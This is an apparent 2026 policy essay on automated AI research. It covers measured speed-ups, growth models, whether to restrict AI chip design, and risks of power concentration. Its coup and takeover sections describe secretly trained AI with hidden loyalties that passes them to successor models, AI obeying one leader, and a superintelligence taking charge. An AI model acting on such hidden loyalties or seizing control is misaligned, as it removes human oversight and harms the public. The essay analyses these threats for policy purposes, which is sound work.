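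OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every human working day. But the agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

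AI is strongest where someone has already set a goal and a way to measure success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models try to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two people closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

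The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. The gain between models is real, but the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers in general, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researchers had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

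### From tasks done to the speed of progress

The share of tasks that AI completes is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and the staff moved to the other 74%. If every task were essential, research would go 35% faster (1/0.74). The gain could be larger if doing more of the automated tasks could partly substitute for the others. Tadepalli's formula gives the maximum speed-up in each case, assuming unlimited automated labour and enough chips for experiments.

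| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if no task can make up for another | Ceiling on Tadepalli's central assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as fast | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |

Automating the last tasks adds the most speed. In the middle column, automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, but going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Progress could therefore speed up modestly for a long time and then sharply. The 26% may understate AI's current effect, because AI helps people with much of the remaining work. Rising automation can also distort a figure weighted by staff time, because people spend less time on tasks AI has taken over.

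Estimates of how much AI tools raise productivity vary widely. A controlled METR study of experienced open-source developers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that tools from early 2025 made them less productive. Later evidence is mostly self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a March poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was about 4 times, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also says its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates their productivity. The tools have improved a great deal since the controlled study, but its result is a good reason to be careful with users' own estimates.

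Even an accurate measure of how much AI raises staff productivity would leave its effect on overall progress unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain the company observed. The author thinks that speeding up staff about 5 times would be enough. The two estimates differ largely because the author and Anthropic disagree about how much progress depends on labour rather than chips.

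The finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled evidently comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) described the finding as a comparison with a year earlier, so the increase could also reflect extra chips and staff. But if AI caused most of the increase, Anthropic's earlier estimate was probably far too cautious, since a 40-fold gain in productivity by October seems unlikely.

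METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

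Capability trends are also hard to interpret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index became either 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast, depending on which model marks the start of the new trend. The post also suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, in which case the jump might be temporary.

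### Why an acceleration might fade

Ideas in many industries have become harder to find, and AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data. However, the model accounts for this effect in β, and estimates of r above 1 mean that research has so far overcome it. The objection is stronger if ideas start getting harder to find faster than they have so far.

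AI might also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training would still need 50.5% of the original computing, so the whole process becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress surges while AI improves whatever is easiest to test and then slows until AI can help with the next obstacle.

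A further objection is that if companies could no longer increase their training compute, automated researchers might find better methods that produced little gain. Gundlach and colleagues, whose study Tadepalli discusses, account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attribute all but about 2.6-fold of it to methods whose advantage depends on scale. A possible reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large scales because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed amount, they might have looked for different methods.

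Research taste, the ability to choose problems and recognise dead ends, may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. This is a persuasive argument for faster progress but a less persuasive one for an explosion, because if people have to choose the direction of every project, the number of good choices they can make eventually limits the pace. Anthropic also thinks AI may acquire taste like any other ability, and Tadepalli notes that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

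An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at running a company or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would change the economy less than a general one, but could still be dangerous if AI also got better at hacking.

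### What each result would mean for policy

If progress would stay gradual, there is much less reason for a special rule on automated research. Regulators could test new models as they appeared, much as they would if people had done all the research. They might still require people to supervise automated researchers, since lack of supervision is the concern behind the Beijing red line, but they could do this without limiting the speed of research. Scher and colleagues' case for a general cap would be largely unaffected, since it does not depend on how fast progress is.

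A temporary rule would be justified if full automation caused a burst of progress that later faded. Several years of progress might arrive in the first year, and a speed limit or waiting period could spread it over a longer time. Governments would need to have the rule ready beforehand.

If r is above 1 and labour can replace experiments, delay matters more, because each doubling takes less time than the last and small leads could grow quickly. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow progress should target efficiency gains rather than capability gains. On his central estimate, reducing the return on efficiency research by about 6% would prevent a self-sustaining explosion. But at the top of his range the reduction would have to be about 60%, and efficiency gains also lower running costs, which is a large part of what makes AI useful to customers.

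If chips are the bottleneck, restricting AI's role in research would slow progress less than limiting the computing available for experiments. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a limit would have to cover all models. When the company placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing went to work on other models. A company observing a waiting period might move its chips to older models in the same way. If better methods help only at larger scales, a cap on training compute would also slow progress in methods, so the cap would stay effective for longer than the threefold yearly improvement implies.

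Better data would help governments choose between these rules. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report how fast their methods improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting on automation and the pace of progress, with auditors inside the companies. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the information could help other developers. Companies would therefore probably resist publishing such figures more strongly than giving them to a regulator in confidence.

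## Whether chip design belongs on the list

If a shortage of chips holds automated research back, AI that designs better chips could remove the obstacle. This is the main reason to restrict chip design alongside machine learning research, as MacAskill's narrow rule for Forethought does. Scher and colleagues would also restrict it, but mainly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes secret data centres harder to detect. How much the first reason matters depends on how quickly manufacturers can turn a better design into large numbers of working chips.

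### Three feedback loops

In Forethought's "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion", Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run models on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes machines TSMC uses). Existing factories can then produce better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. The chip production loop also needs robots, to build and run more factories.

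| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, much less for post-training | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and produce a stock of new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy on Earth |

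The percentages assume that AI has fully automated the work and that nothing outside the loop, such as regulation, slows it down. Both the percentages and the figures for possible gains are very rough guesses from March 2025.

The delays differ widely within each loop. Developers could implement and test some post-training improvements in a day. An improvement to ASML's machines has to wait until someone has built and installed the new machines, but a factory can often start producing a new chip design within weeks. Forethought estimates that it would then take about 12 months to make as many new chips as already exist, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling in roughly that time. A company could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a bigger share of the new chips.

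The chip technology loop is slower than the software loop, but each cycle may bring a larger improvement. Historically, each doubling of spending on hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. That corresponds to an r of about 5 in the growth model for software, where central estimates range from about 0.8 to 1.9. The comparison overstates the advantage of chips, because the hardware figure includes laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking, and AI would supply only the thinking. Chips are also getting closer to physical limits, with perhaps a hundredfold improvement left in current technology.

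Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research before hardware research, because AI companies can collect training data from their own staff, while much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Hardware experiments also need physical equipment. In one of their scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after a roughly thousandfold gain, and progress picks up later through better chips and more factories. Restricting chip design would be most useful in that scenario, because if software alone could drive an explosion, most of it would be over before the new chips arrived.

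### What AI does in chip design now

Chip companies have used AI for parts of the design work for several years. Google's AlphaChip arranges the circuit blocks on its AI chips, called TPUs, and has done more of the layout with each generation up to the sixth, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a newer system, AlphaEvolve, proposed a circuit so efficient that engineers built it into the next generation of TPUs.

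Nvidia has fully automated the job of redrawing its library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits each time it moves to a new manufacturing process. This used to take eight engineers about ten months, and an AI system now does it overnight on a single chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Another Nvidia system designs arithmetic circuits that are 20% to 30% better than human designs, with layouts that *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* calls "bizarre". Nvidia still considers itself a long way from having AI design chips without people.

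OpenAI took nine months to bring its first chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work, but the company also credits its partner Broadcom's expertise, so it is unclear how much time AI saved. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), the chip is meant for inference (running finished models) rather than training.

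Start-ups are trying to automate the whole process. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, write that a new chip usually costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. In December 2025, AI agents at their company, Verkor, built a simple processor in 12 hours. By May 2026 the agents could handle tasks 80 times as large, and in 80 hours they designed an accelerator for running language models from a research paper, existing software and about a page of instructions. In August, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and checked an AI chip in under two weeks, from a specification written by two people.

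A third example is Frostbite, a general-purpose processor designed by AI agents. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that in tests before manufacture it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional simple processor. People had chosen 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune the design (TechSpot, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*, 2026). On the other 15, Frostbite still did 3.83 times as much work per watt, so tuning explains only a small part of the gain.

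These results are impressive, but designing a leading data centre chip is a much bigger job. Verkor's accelerator would occupy about 6 square millimetres of silicon, while the largest AI chips occupy several hundred. Verkor's agents fitted their design to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reprogram to imitate other chips, but tested it only in simulation. Architect Labs ran its design on an FPGA. Neither design had been manufactured. Current models also struggle with some chip design tools. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks in physical design, the stage that turns a circuit description into a layout, and found that they understood the concepts much better than they could carry out the work.

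### What a restriction would prevent

Better chips would matter most if computing power, rather than the number of researchers, limits the pace of AI research, since chips twice as fast would allow twice as many experiments. Better inference chips would also help, because automated researchers run on them and because reinforcement learning requires a model to make very many attempts at each kind of task.

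Better chips also make it cheaper to reach a compute cap. Unlike better training methods, they do not weaken a cap that everyone obeys. They mainly help those who break the cap, and anyone who runs permitted models for longer.

Suppose someone hides 10,000 H100s, about the size below which a secret site becomes hard to find. On the optimistic assumptions in the MIRI draft, each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the site would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. With chips ten times as efficient, a site using the same amount of electricity would need less than four months. Inspectors looking for unusual power use would then have much less time to find the site, and it would be no easier to detect.

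Cheaper computing would also make small clusters a problem. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because few individuals own that many. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same computing power would cost $50,000 instead of $500,000. The legal limit would stay the same, because the draft measures clusters by computing power rather than by number of chips, but many more people could afford to reach or exceed it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the list of restricted research might have to expand to include consumer hardware that is good at training AI.

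### Reasons to leave it out

Manufacturing already slows this loop. Suppose a company designs a chip in nine months, as OpenAI did, then takes 12 months to build up a stock that matches the old one. Each generation takes 21 months. If AI made design instantaneous, a generation would take 12 months, so new ones would arrive 1.75 times as often. If design had previously taken 36 months, they would arrive four times as often. Companies can work on several designs at once, and Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems at Google in a single year. But each chip must still be manufactured before it can run the AI that designs its successor.

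The delay limits how often chips improve, but not how much they improve each time. *Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) describes a report that Google is developing a chip with its Gemini model built permanently into the silicon, which could be up to ten times as efficient. Google would not have it until 2028. Governments would have about two years to prepare, though such a large gain could still abruptly change the pace of automated research.

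A few companies also control production. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips use. A chip design is of little use without a factory, whereas a new training method is useful as soon as someone discovers it. Governments could therefore leave chip design unrestricted and control production instead. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, inspectors would track AI chips from fabrication to installation, and the Executive Council could limit how many chips factories produce each year. Governments relying on that limit would have to set it in total computing power, since better designs would weaken a limit on the number of chips. China's growing domestic industry makes production harder to control without Chinese cooperation, although China would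 be one of the two leading members of the MIRI treaty.

AI that designs chips has many uses outside AI. *RFChipAgent* (Khodkumbhe, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that designed radio amplifiers under human supervision. The Verkor system that designed an AI accelerator also designed a fast encryption circuit. Cadence and Synopsys are the two biggest suppliers of chip design software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026). Both now offer AI agents, as does Siemens (*Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, 2026). A ban on chip design agents would affect companies that make chips for phones and cars.

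A treaty might even need new AI chips. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows for monitoring devices built into chips, including a way to disable the chips remotely, and calls for the treaty's agency to lead research on better devices. This does not directly conflict with the ban on better chips, because a chip could have new monitoring features without being faster. But owners would have little reason to replace working chips with equally fast ones that a foreign government could switch off. Governments could wait until the old chips wore out, which usually takes a few years, or permit a modest gain in performance to encourage owners to switch sooner.

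### The narrow rule and the broad one

MacAskill's rule would cover only large training runs for AI that can meaningfully automate chip design. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict research on designing better AI chips and on better ways to make them or their components, whether people or machines do it.

The narrow rule has trouble with the compute threshold because good chip designers do not have to be very large models. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a model with 65 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens. A variant of it runs the company's chip design platform. By the usual rule of thumb, its pre-training took:

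6 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than 0.5% of the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. The company developed the model for $32 million, so many others could afford to do the same. Smaller models can do parts of the work. The model in *ChipMATE* (2026) has only 9 billion parameters, but it wrote code for circuits better than most models 20 to 1,000 times its size. Of the large models, only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were comparable, each scoring higher than it on two tests and lower on two.

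Above the threshold, the rule could forbid too much. Verkor's agents ran on general frontier models, and the company attributes much of their improvement to newer versions. If the rule were based on ability, it could prohibit general models that are good at coding while permitting specialised chip-design systems. "Automate chip design" is also hard to define because the work consists of many separate jobs. AI already does some of them entirely, such as work on Nvidia's circuit library, and others hardly at all.

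The broad rule on chip design is easier to define because inspectors can test the product. They can measure how many operations a chip performs per second and per watt and compare the results with those of the best existing chip. They can also currently recognise AI chips by their large amounts of fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, so a radio amplifier would clearly be legal. The threshold for a violation is less clear because the chip clauses don't say how large an improvement must be, whereas the draft restricts improvements in training methods only if they are significant or dramatic. A chip design that was 1% more efficient could therefore count as restricted research, though the agency might allow it under monitoring.

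The clause on fabrication is much harder to confine to AI. Factories use some of the same processes for AI chips and phone chips, so a better process for phones would usually benefit AI too. Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring production would have little effect on other chips. That is plausible for monitoring, but not for a ban on better manufacturing. They include the clause because someone might find a way to make AI chips outside the few factories that inspectors can watch. A rule limited to techniques that make secret production easier would address that danger with much less effect on other chips. It would still be hard to enforce, since relevant hardware companies may employ around a million people. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the companies rather than individuals, because a small group could not build a chip factory.

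The broad rule would also do more, because human engineers made AI chips much more efficient long before AI could help them, and their improvements would make a training cap just as easy to break as AI-designed ones would. A cap meant to last for decades therefore needs some limit on better chips, whoever designs them. A regime concerned mainly with a sudden software explosion needs such a limit less. It could leave chip design off the list at first and limit the total computing power that factories produce, then add chip design if software progress stalled and companies began to rely on new chips to restart it.

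## How each restriction would affect the concentration of power

MacAskill wants to restrict automated AI research partly because whoever did it first might come to dominate everyone else. Some critics worry instead that a restriction would give that dominance to whoever administers it. Both worries are about the concentration of power, in which a few people gain so much control that nobody else can stop or remove them.

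One state might dominate others, for instance if it could shut down their power grids and armed forces at will. One company might become more powerful than its rivals and the government meant to regulate it. Or a small group within a state or company might seize control of it, as in a coup. A measure that reduces one of these risks can increase another. If a government took over the leading AI company, the company could no longer defy the state, but a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would have a much stronger tool.

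### How six months could become five years

Suppose two companies progress at the same pace and one is six months ahead. The leader automates its AI research and from then on moves ten times as fast, which GovAI considers possible within about 18 months of full automation if no bottleneck gets in the way. The rival needs another six months to reach the point where the leader automated. In that time the leader makes 10 × 6 = 60 months, or five years, of ordinary progress. In general:

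gap when the rival automates = original lead × speed-up

If automating AI research made progress ten times as fast, a developer six months ahead of its rival would still be six months ahead once both had automated, but those six months would contain ten times as much progress. Even a one-month lead would contain ten months of progress at the earlier pace. This matters if the leader can use that time to do something the rival cannot undo.

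*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also discusses this widening gap in capability. Ord considers, among other restrictions, a limit on how much capability may increase each month. If such a limit held the leader in the example to three times the ordinary pace, the gap would reach 18 months instead of 60.

The example makes four assumptions:

- Nobody steals the leader's models or methods.
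- Rivals cannot copy them from what the leader sells or publishes.
- The speed-up lasts.
- The leader can turn better AI into power over others.

### Theft and imitation

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks a rival could easily steal the leader's models. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal the most advanced system in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If a rival stole the system two months after the leader automated AI research, the gap between them would have grown to two years, but the theft would close it if the rival had enough chips to run the system.

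Theft of model weights would make dominance less likely, but Christiano expects that it would also leave companies unable to slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong, because a competitor would have the same models. Nearly every proposal for controlling AI requires companies to protect their weights, but better security also lets a leader keep its advantage for longer.

Imitation is slower than theft but harder to prevent. GovAI mentions that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and cites a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If rivals could always copy the leader's work after four months, the gap could never exceed the progress the leader had made in that time. At ten times the ordinary pace, the leader would make 40 months of progress in four months, so imitation at today's speed would reduce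 the five-year gap by only a third.

Even that may be optimistic, because rivals learn much of what they copy by studying released models or training on their outputs. They could not do this with a model that its developer never released. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected developers to keep AI with advanced research skills for internal use.

### A burst that fades

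If each company progressed at ten times the ordinary pace for only three months after automating its AI research, the gap between companies would open and then close. The table shows this gap in months of ordinary progress.

| Months after the leader automates | Gap if the tenfold pace lasts | Gap if it lasts three months for each company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 33 |
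| 9 | 60 | 6 |

Nine months into the short burst, the rival would again be half a year behind, as it was at the start. The leader would have a large advantage for only a few months, so it would need a way to use it quickly. But if progress kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing even after the rival had automated its research, because the leader would always be at a later, faster stage of progress.

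### From better AI to power

The last assumption is the hardest to test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the debate among international relations scholars. Some fear that superintelligent AI could find and destroy a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that now protects the major powers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countries could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others point out that even a brilliant weapon design must still be procured and produced, which AI may not speed up much.

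The assumption is most plausible where the work is digital. GovAI gives cyberspace as an example of a field where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and suggests that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Companies could also make money from better software without building anything physical. But a company five years ahead would still need a government's permission to run its data centres, and police could shut them down. To escape that control, the company would first have to win over, deceive or intimidate officials.

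A lead would also be of little use to people who could not control their AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could win the race and then find that the superintelligence was in charge.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

A group that wants to seize power has always needed many other people, including soldiers to follow its orders, officials to process its paperwork, and engineers to keep its systems running. Any of them might refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing their work instead.

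AI could concentrate power in several ways. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him or her. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or a few insiders could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. GovAI expects that automating important state functions would eventually reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs.

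Automated research would make a hidden loyalty harder to notice, because fewer researchers would read the training code. It would also leave fewer potential whistleblowers, and Forethought partly relies on whistleblowers to catch companies that violate its proposed monopoly. Today hundreds of people may have to know about a major training project. If a dozen people and thousands of AI agents could run one, only those dozen people could object.

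But such a coup would not require a lead over other countries, or any further research. A government could replace officials with models that every proposal would permit. Limits on AI research would delay the most capable replacements, but they would do little to stop a leader who already had obedient ones. GovAI therefore recommends separate measures, such as requiring AI systems to follow the law, publishing key information about how government systems should behave, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another.

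### Models that never leave the company

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a study of internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its models on its own work. It argues that the most advanced systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. Skilled researchers are a company's scarcest resource, so it gains more from automating their work than from selling others access to the models that can do it. Keeping the models private also helps the company avoid outside oversight and gives its competitors less to copy.

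If Apollo is right, outsiders could badly misjudge who was ahead and by how much. The few people with access inside a company could have capabilities the public did not know existed. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not help, and might make this worse. If a regulator blocked the release of a dangerous model but let staff keep using it, the public would be safer from misuse, but the gap between insiders and everyone else would grow.

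A limit on internal use addresses the problem more directly. During Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, the company could not use its best model to pull further ahead, but it could still use the model for other purposes, including lobbying or hacking. Someone worried about coups would therefore also want outsiders to know that the model exists and what it can do, perhaps through Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators.

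### Whether states would sabotage a leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any major power would interfere with a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, covertly at first and by bombing the project if nothing else worked. They think governments will expect this of one another and be deterred from trying. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

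Rendall and colleagues offer some historical support for this, noting that states have gone to war when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Trump has also given rivals reason to worry by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a paper from RAND, a research organisation, on how the United States can secure geopolitical advantage on the way to superintelligence. RAND's strategy also aims to ensure humanity's survival and includes ways to verify agreements, but a Chinese planner might pay more attention to the goal of American advantage.

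Rendall and colleagues still see reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

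That condition is a serious problem for deterrence, because the explosion would take place largely inside a company. In the worked example, the lead grows by nine months of ordinary progress every month. A government that needed two months to confirm what was happening would face a gap of two years, and after four months the gap would be three and a half years. The government would have good reason to act on suspicion rather than wait for proof, and it might attack a company that was doing nothing unusual.

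GovAI also warns that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke conflict, even if no one would achieve one. It wants governments to say in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research, and to share information about incidents and early warning signs. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a confrontation. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

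A restriction that both sides could check would remove much of the reason to attack. The threat of sabotage is a poor substitute for such a restriction, but it might push governments to reach an agreement and then keep to it. The MIRI draft, for example, allows military action against violators.

### Giving one project the most powerful tool

Under Forethought's proposal, only the international project could automate AI research. If automated research is as powerful as MacAskill expects, whoever controlled the project would have an advantage that no company has today. They would be in the position of the leader in the example, and the law would prevent any rival from catching up.

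Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers the concentration of power one of the main ways in which restraint could do more harm than good. Carlsmith argues that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power, especially if they are meant to let safety research continue and development resume when it is safe. Someone has to hold the advanced models that safety researchers study, and someone has to decide when development can resume. A plain ban creates fewer of these roles, so it may concentrate power less than a more flexible arrangement, although it still needs strong enforcement. Carlsmith also doubts that a body with a world government's monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the danger from AI.

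Restraint by a single cautious company or country largely avoids this problem, because nobody has to enforce it on others. But it lasts only as long as that company or country stays ahead, and Carlsmith worries that it could also help authoritarian governments gain ground. Someone who fears China winning the AI race more than an American-led monopoly would probably accept the monopoly.

MacAskill hopes that access to useful AI would keep countries outside the project from racing. He adds that it would make them richer, so they would have more to lose by threatening the arrangement, and that outside companies might be able to buy shares in the project. These benefits would probably satisfy a country that wanted economic growth, but they would not reassure one that feared coercion, since better forecasts would not protect it from a project that could do years of research in months. Such a country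 would want a vote on how the project used its AI, or a veto over it.

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the reverse of a monopoly. Under its plan, humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research would be public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. Countries would also deliberately make it possible to destroy one another's computing power if the agreement broke down. Since everyone would see each new method at once, nobody could gain a long secret lead.

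By keeping research open, however, the plan would give everyone, including anyone with a hidden cluster, the better training methods that the MIRI draft forbids people to publish. A government's choice between a monopoly and open research depends on whether it is more afraid of one group having dangerous AI or of many groups having it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making it harder for new competitors to enter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei's November plan of this, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had already rejected the idea that Anthropic needed a law to slow down, telling Amodei in September, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026; see also Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

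Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, so investors would penalize a delay. Anthropic has since delayed its next model anyway, but only by weeks.

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, because some of Amodei's proposals would cost small companies proportionally more. If outside testing and embedded evaluators cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of a $10 billion research budget but 10% of a $100 million one. A licensing requirement would also favour established companies, which have lawyers, safety staff and a record to show the regulator.

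Sacks made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley. Training costs support his prediction. At the cost per operation of Ricursive Intelligence's $32 million model, a start-up could cross the threshold for about $68 million. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or exempting companies with low revenue, so the flaw is a reason to change the bill rather than to reject regulation.

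Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and replies in the September essay that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". Outsiders cannot easily check a company's intentions. The response of its competitors is more informative. The heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI quickly supported the September call for a slowdown, which they would be unlikely to do if it helped only Anthropic. But they all run large AI businesses, so their support does not show that the rules would be fair to small companies.

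Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion of Amodei but draws the opposite conclusion. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. On this view, the remedy for regulatory capture is regulation that the companies do not write. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, likewise stresses that Amodei wants the government to impose his proposals on every frontier company.

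The waiting period is harder to call capture than the rest of the plan, because it would mainly burden the leading companies, including Anthropic. A company whose newest model was much better than its last would lose the most, while a start-up that used older models would lose almost nothing. The greater danger is that officials might misuse it. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, and GovAI warns that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A fixed wait for everyone would prevent that, but the agency would then have less power to hold back an unusually dangerous model.

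### Who could still do the restricted work

A flat training cap narrows the gap between developers, because those behind can catch up to the limit while the leaders have to stop there. The advantage then shifts to whoever has the most chips for running permitted models. A cap that licensed developers can exceed does less to narrow the gap, since the companies most likely to get a licence are already ahead.

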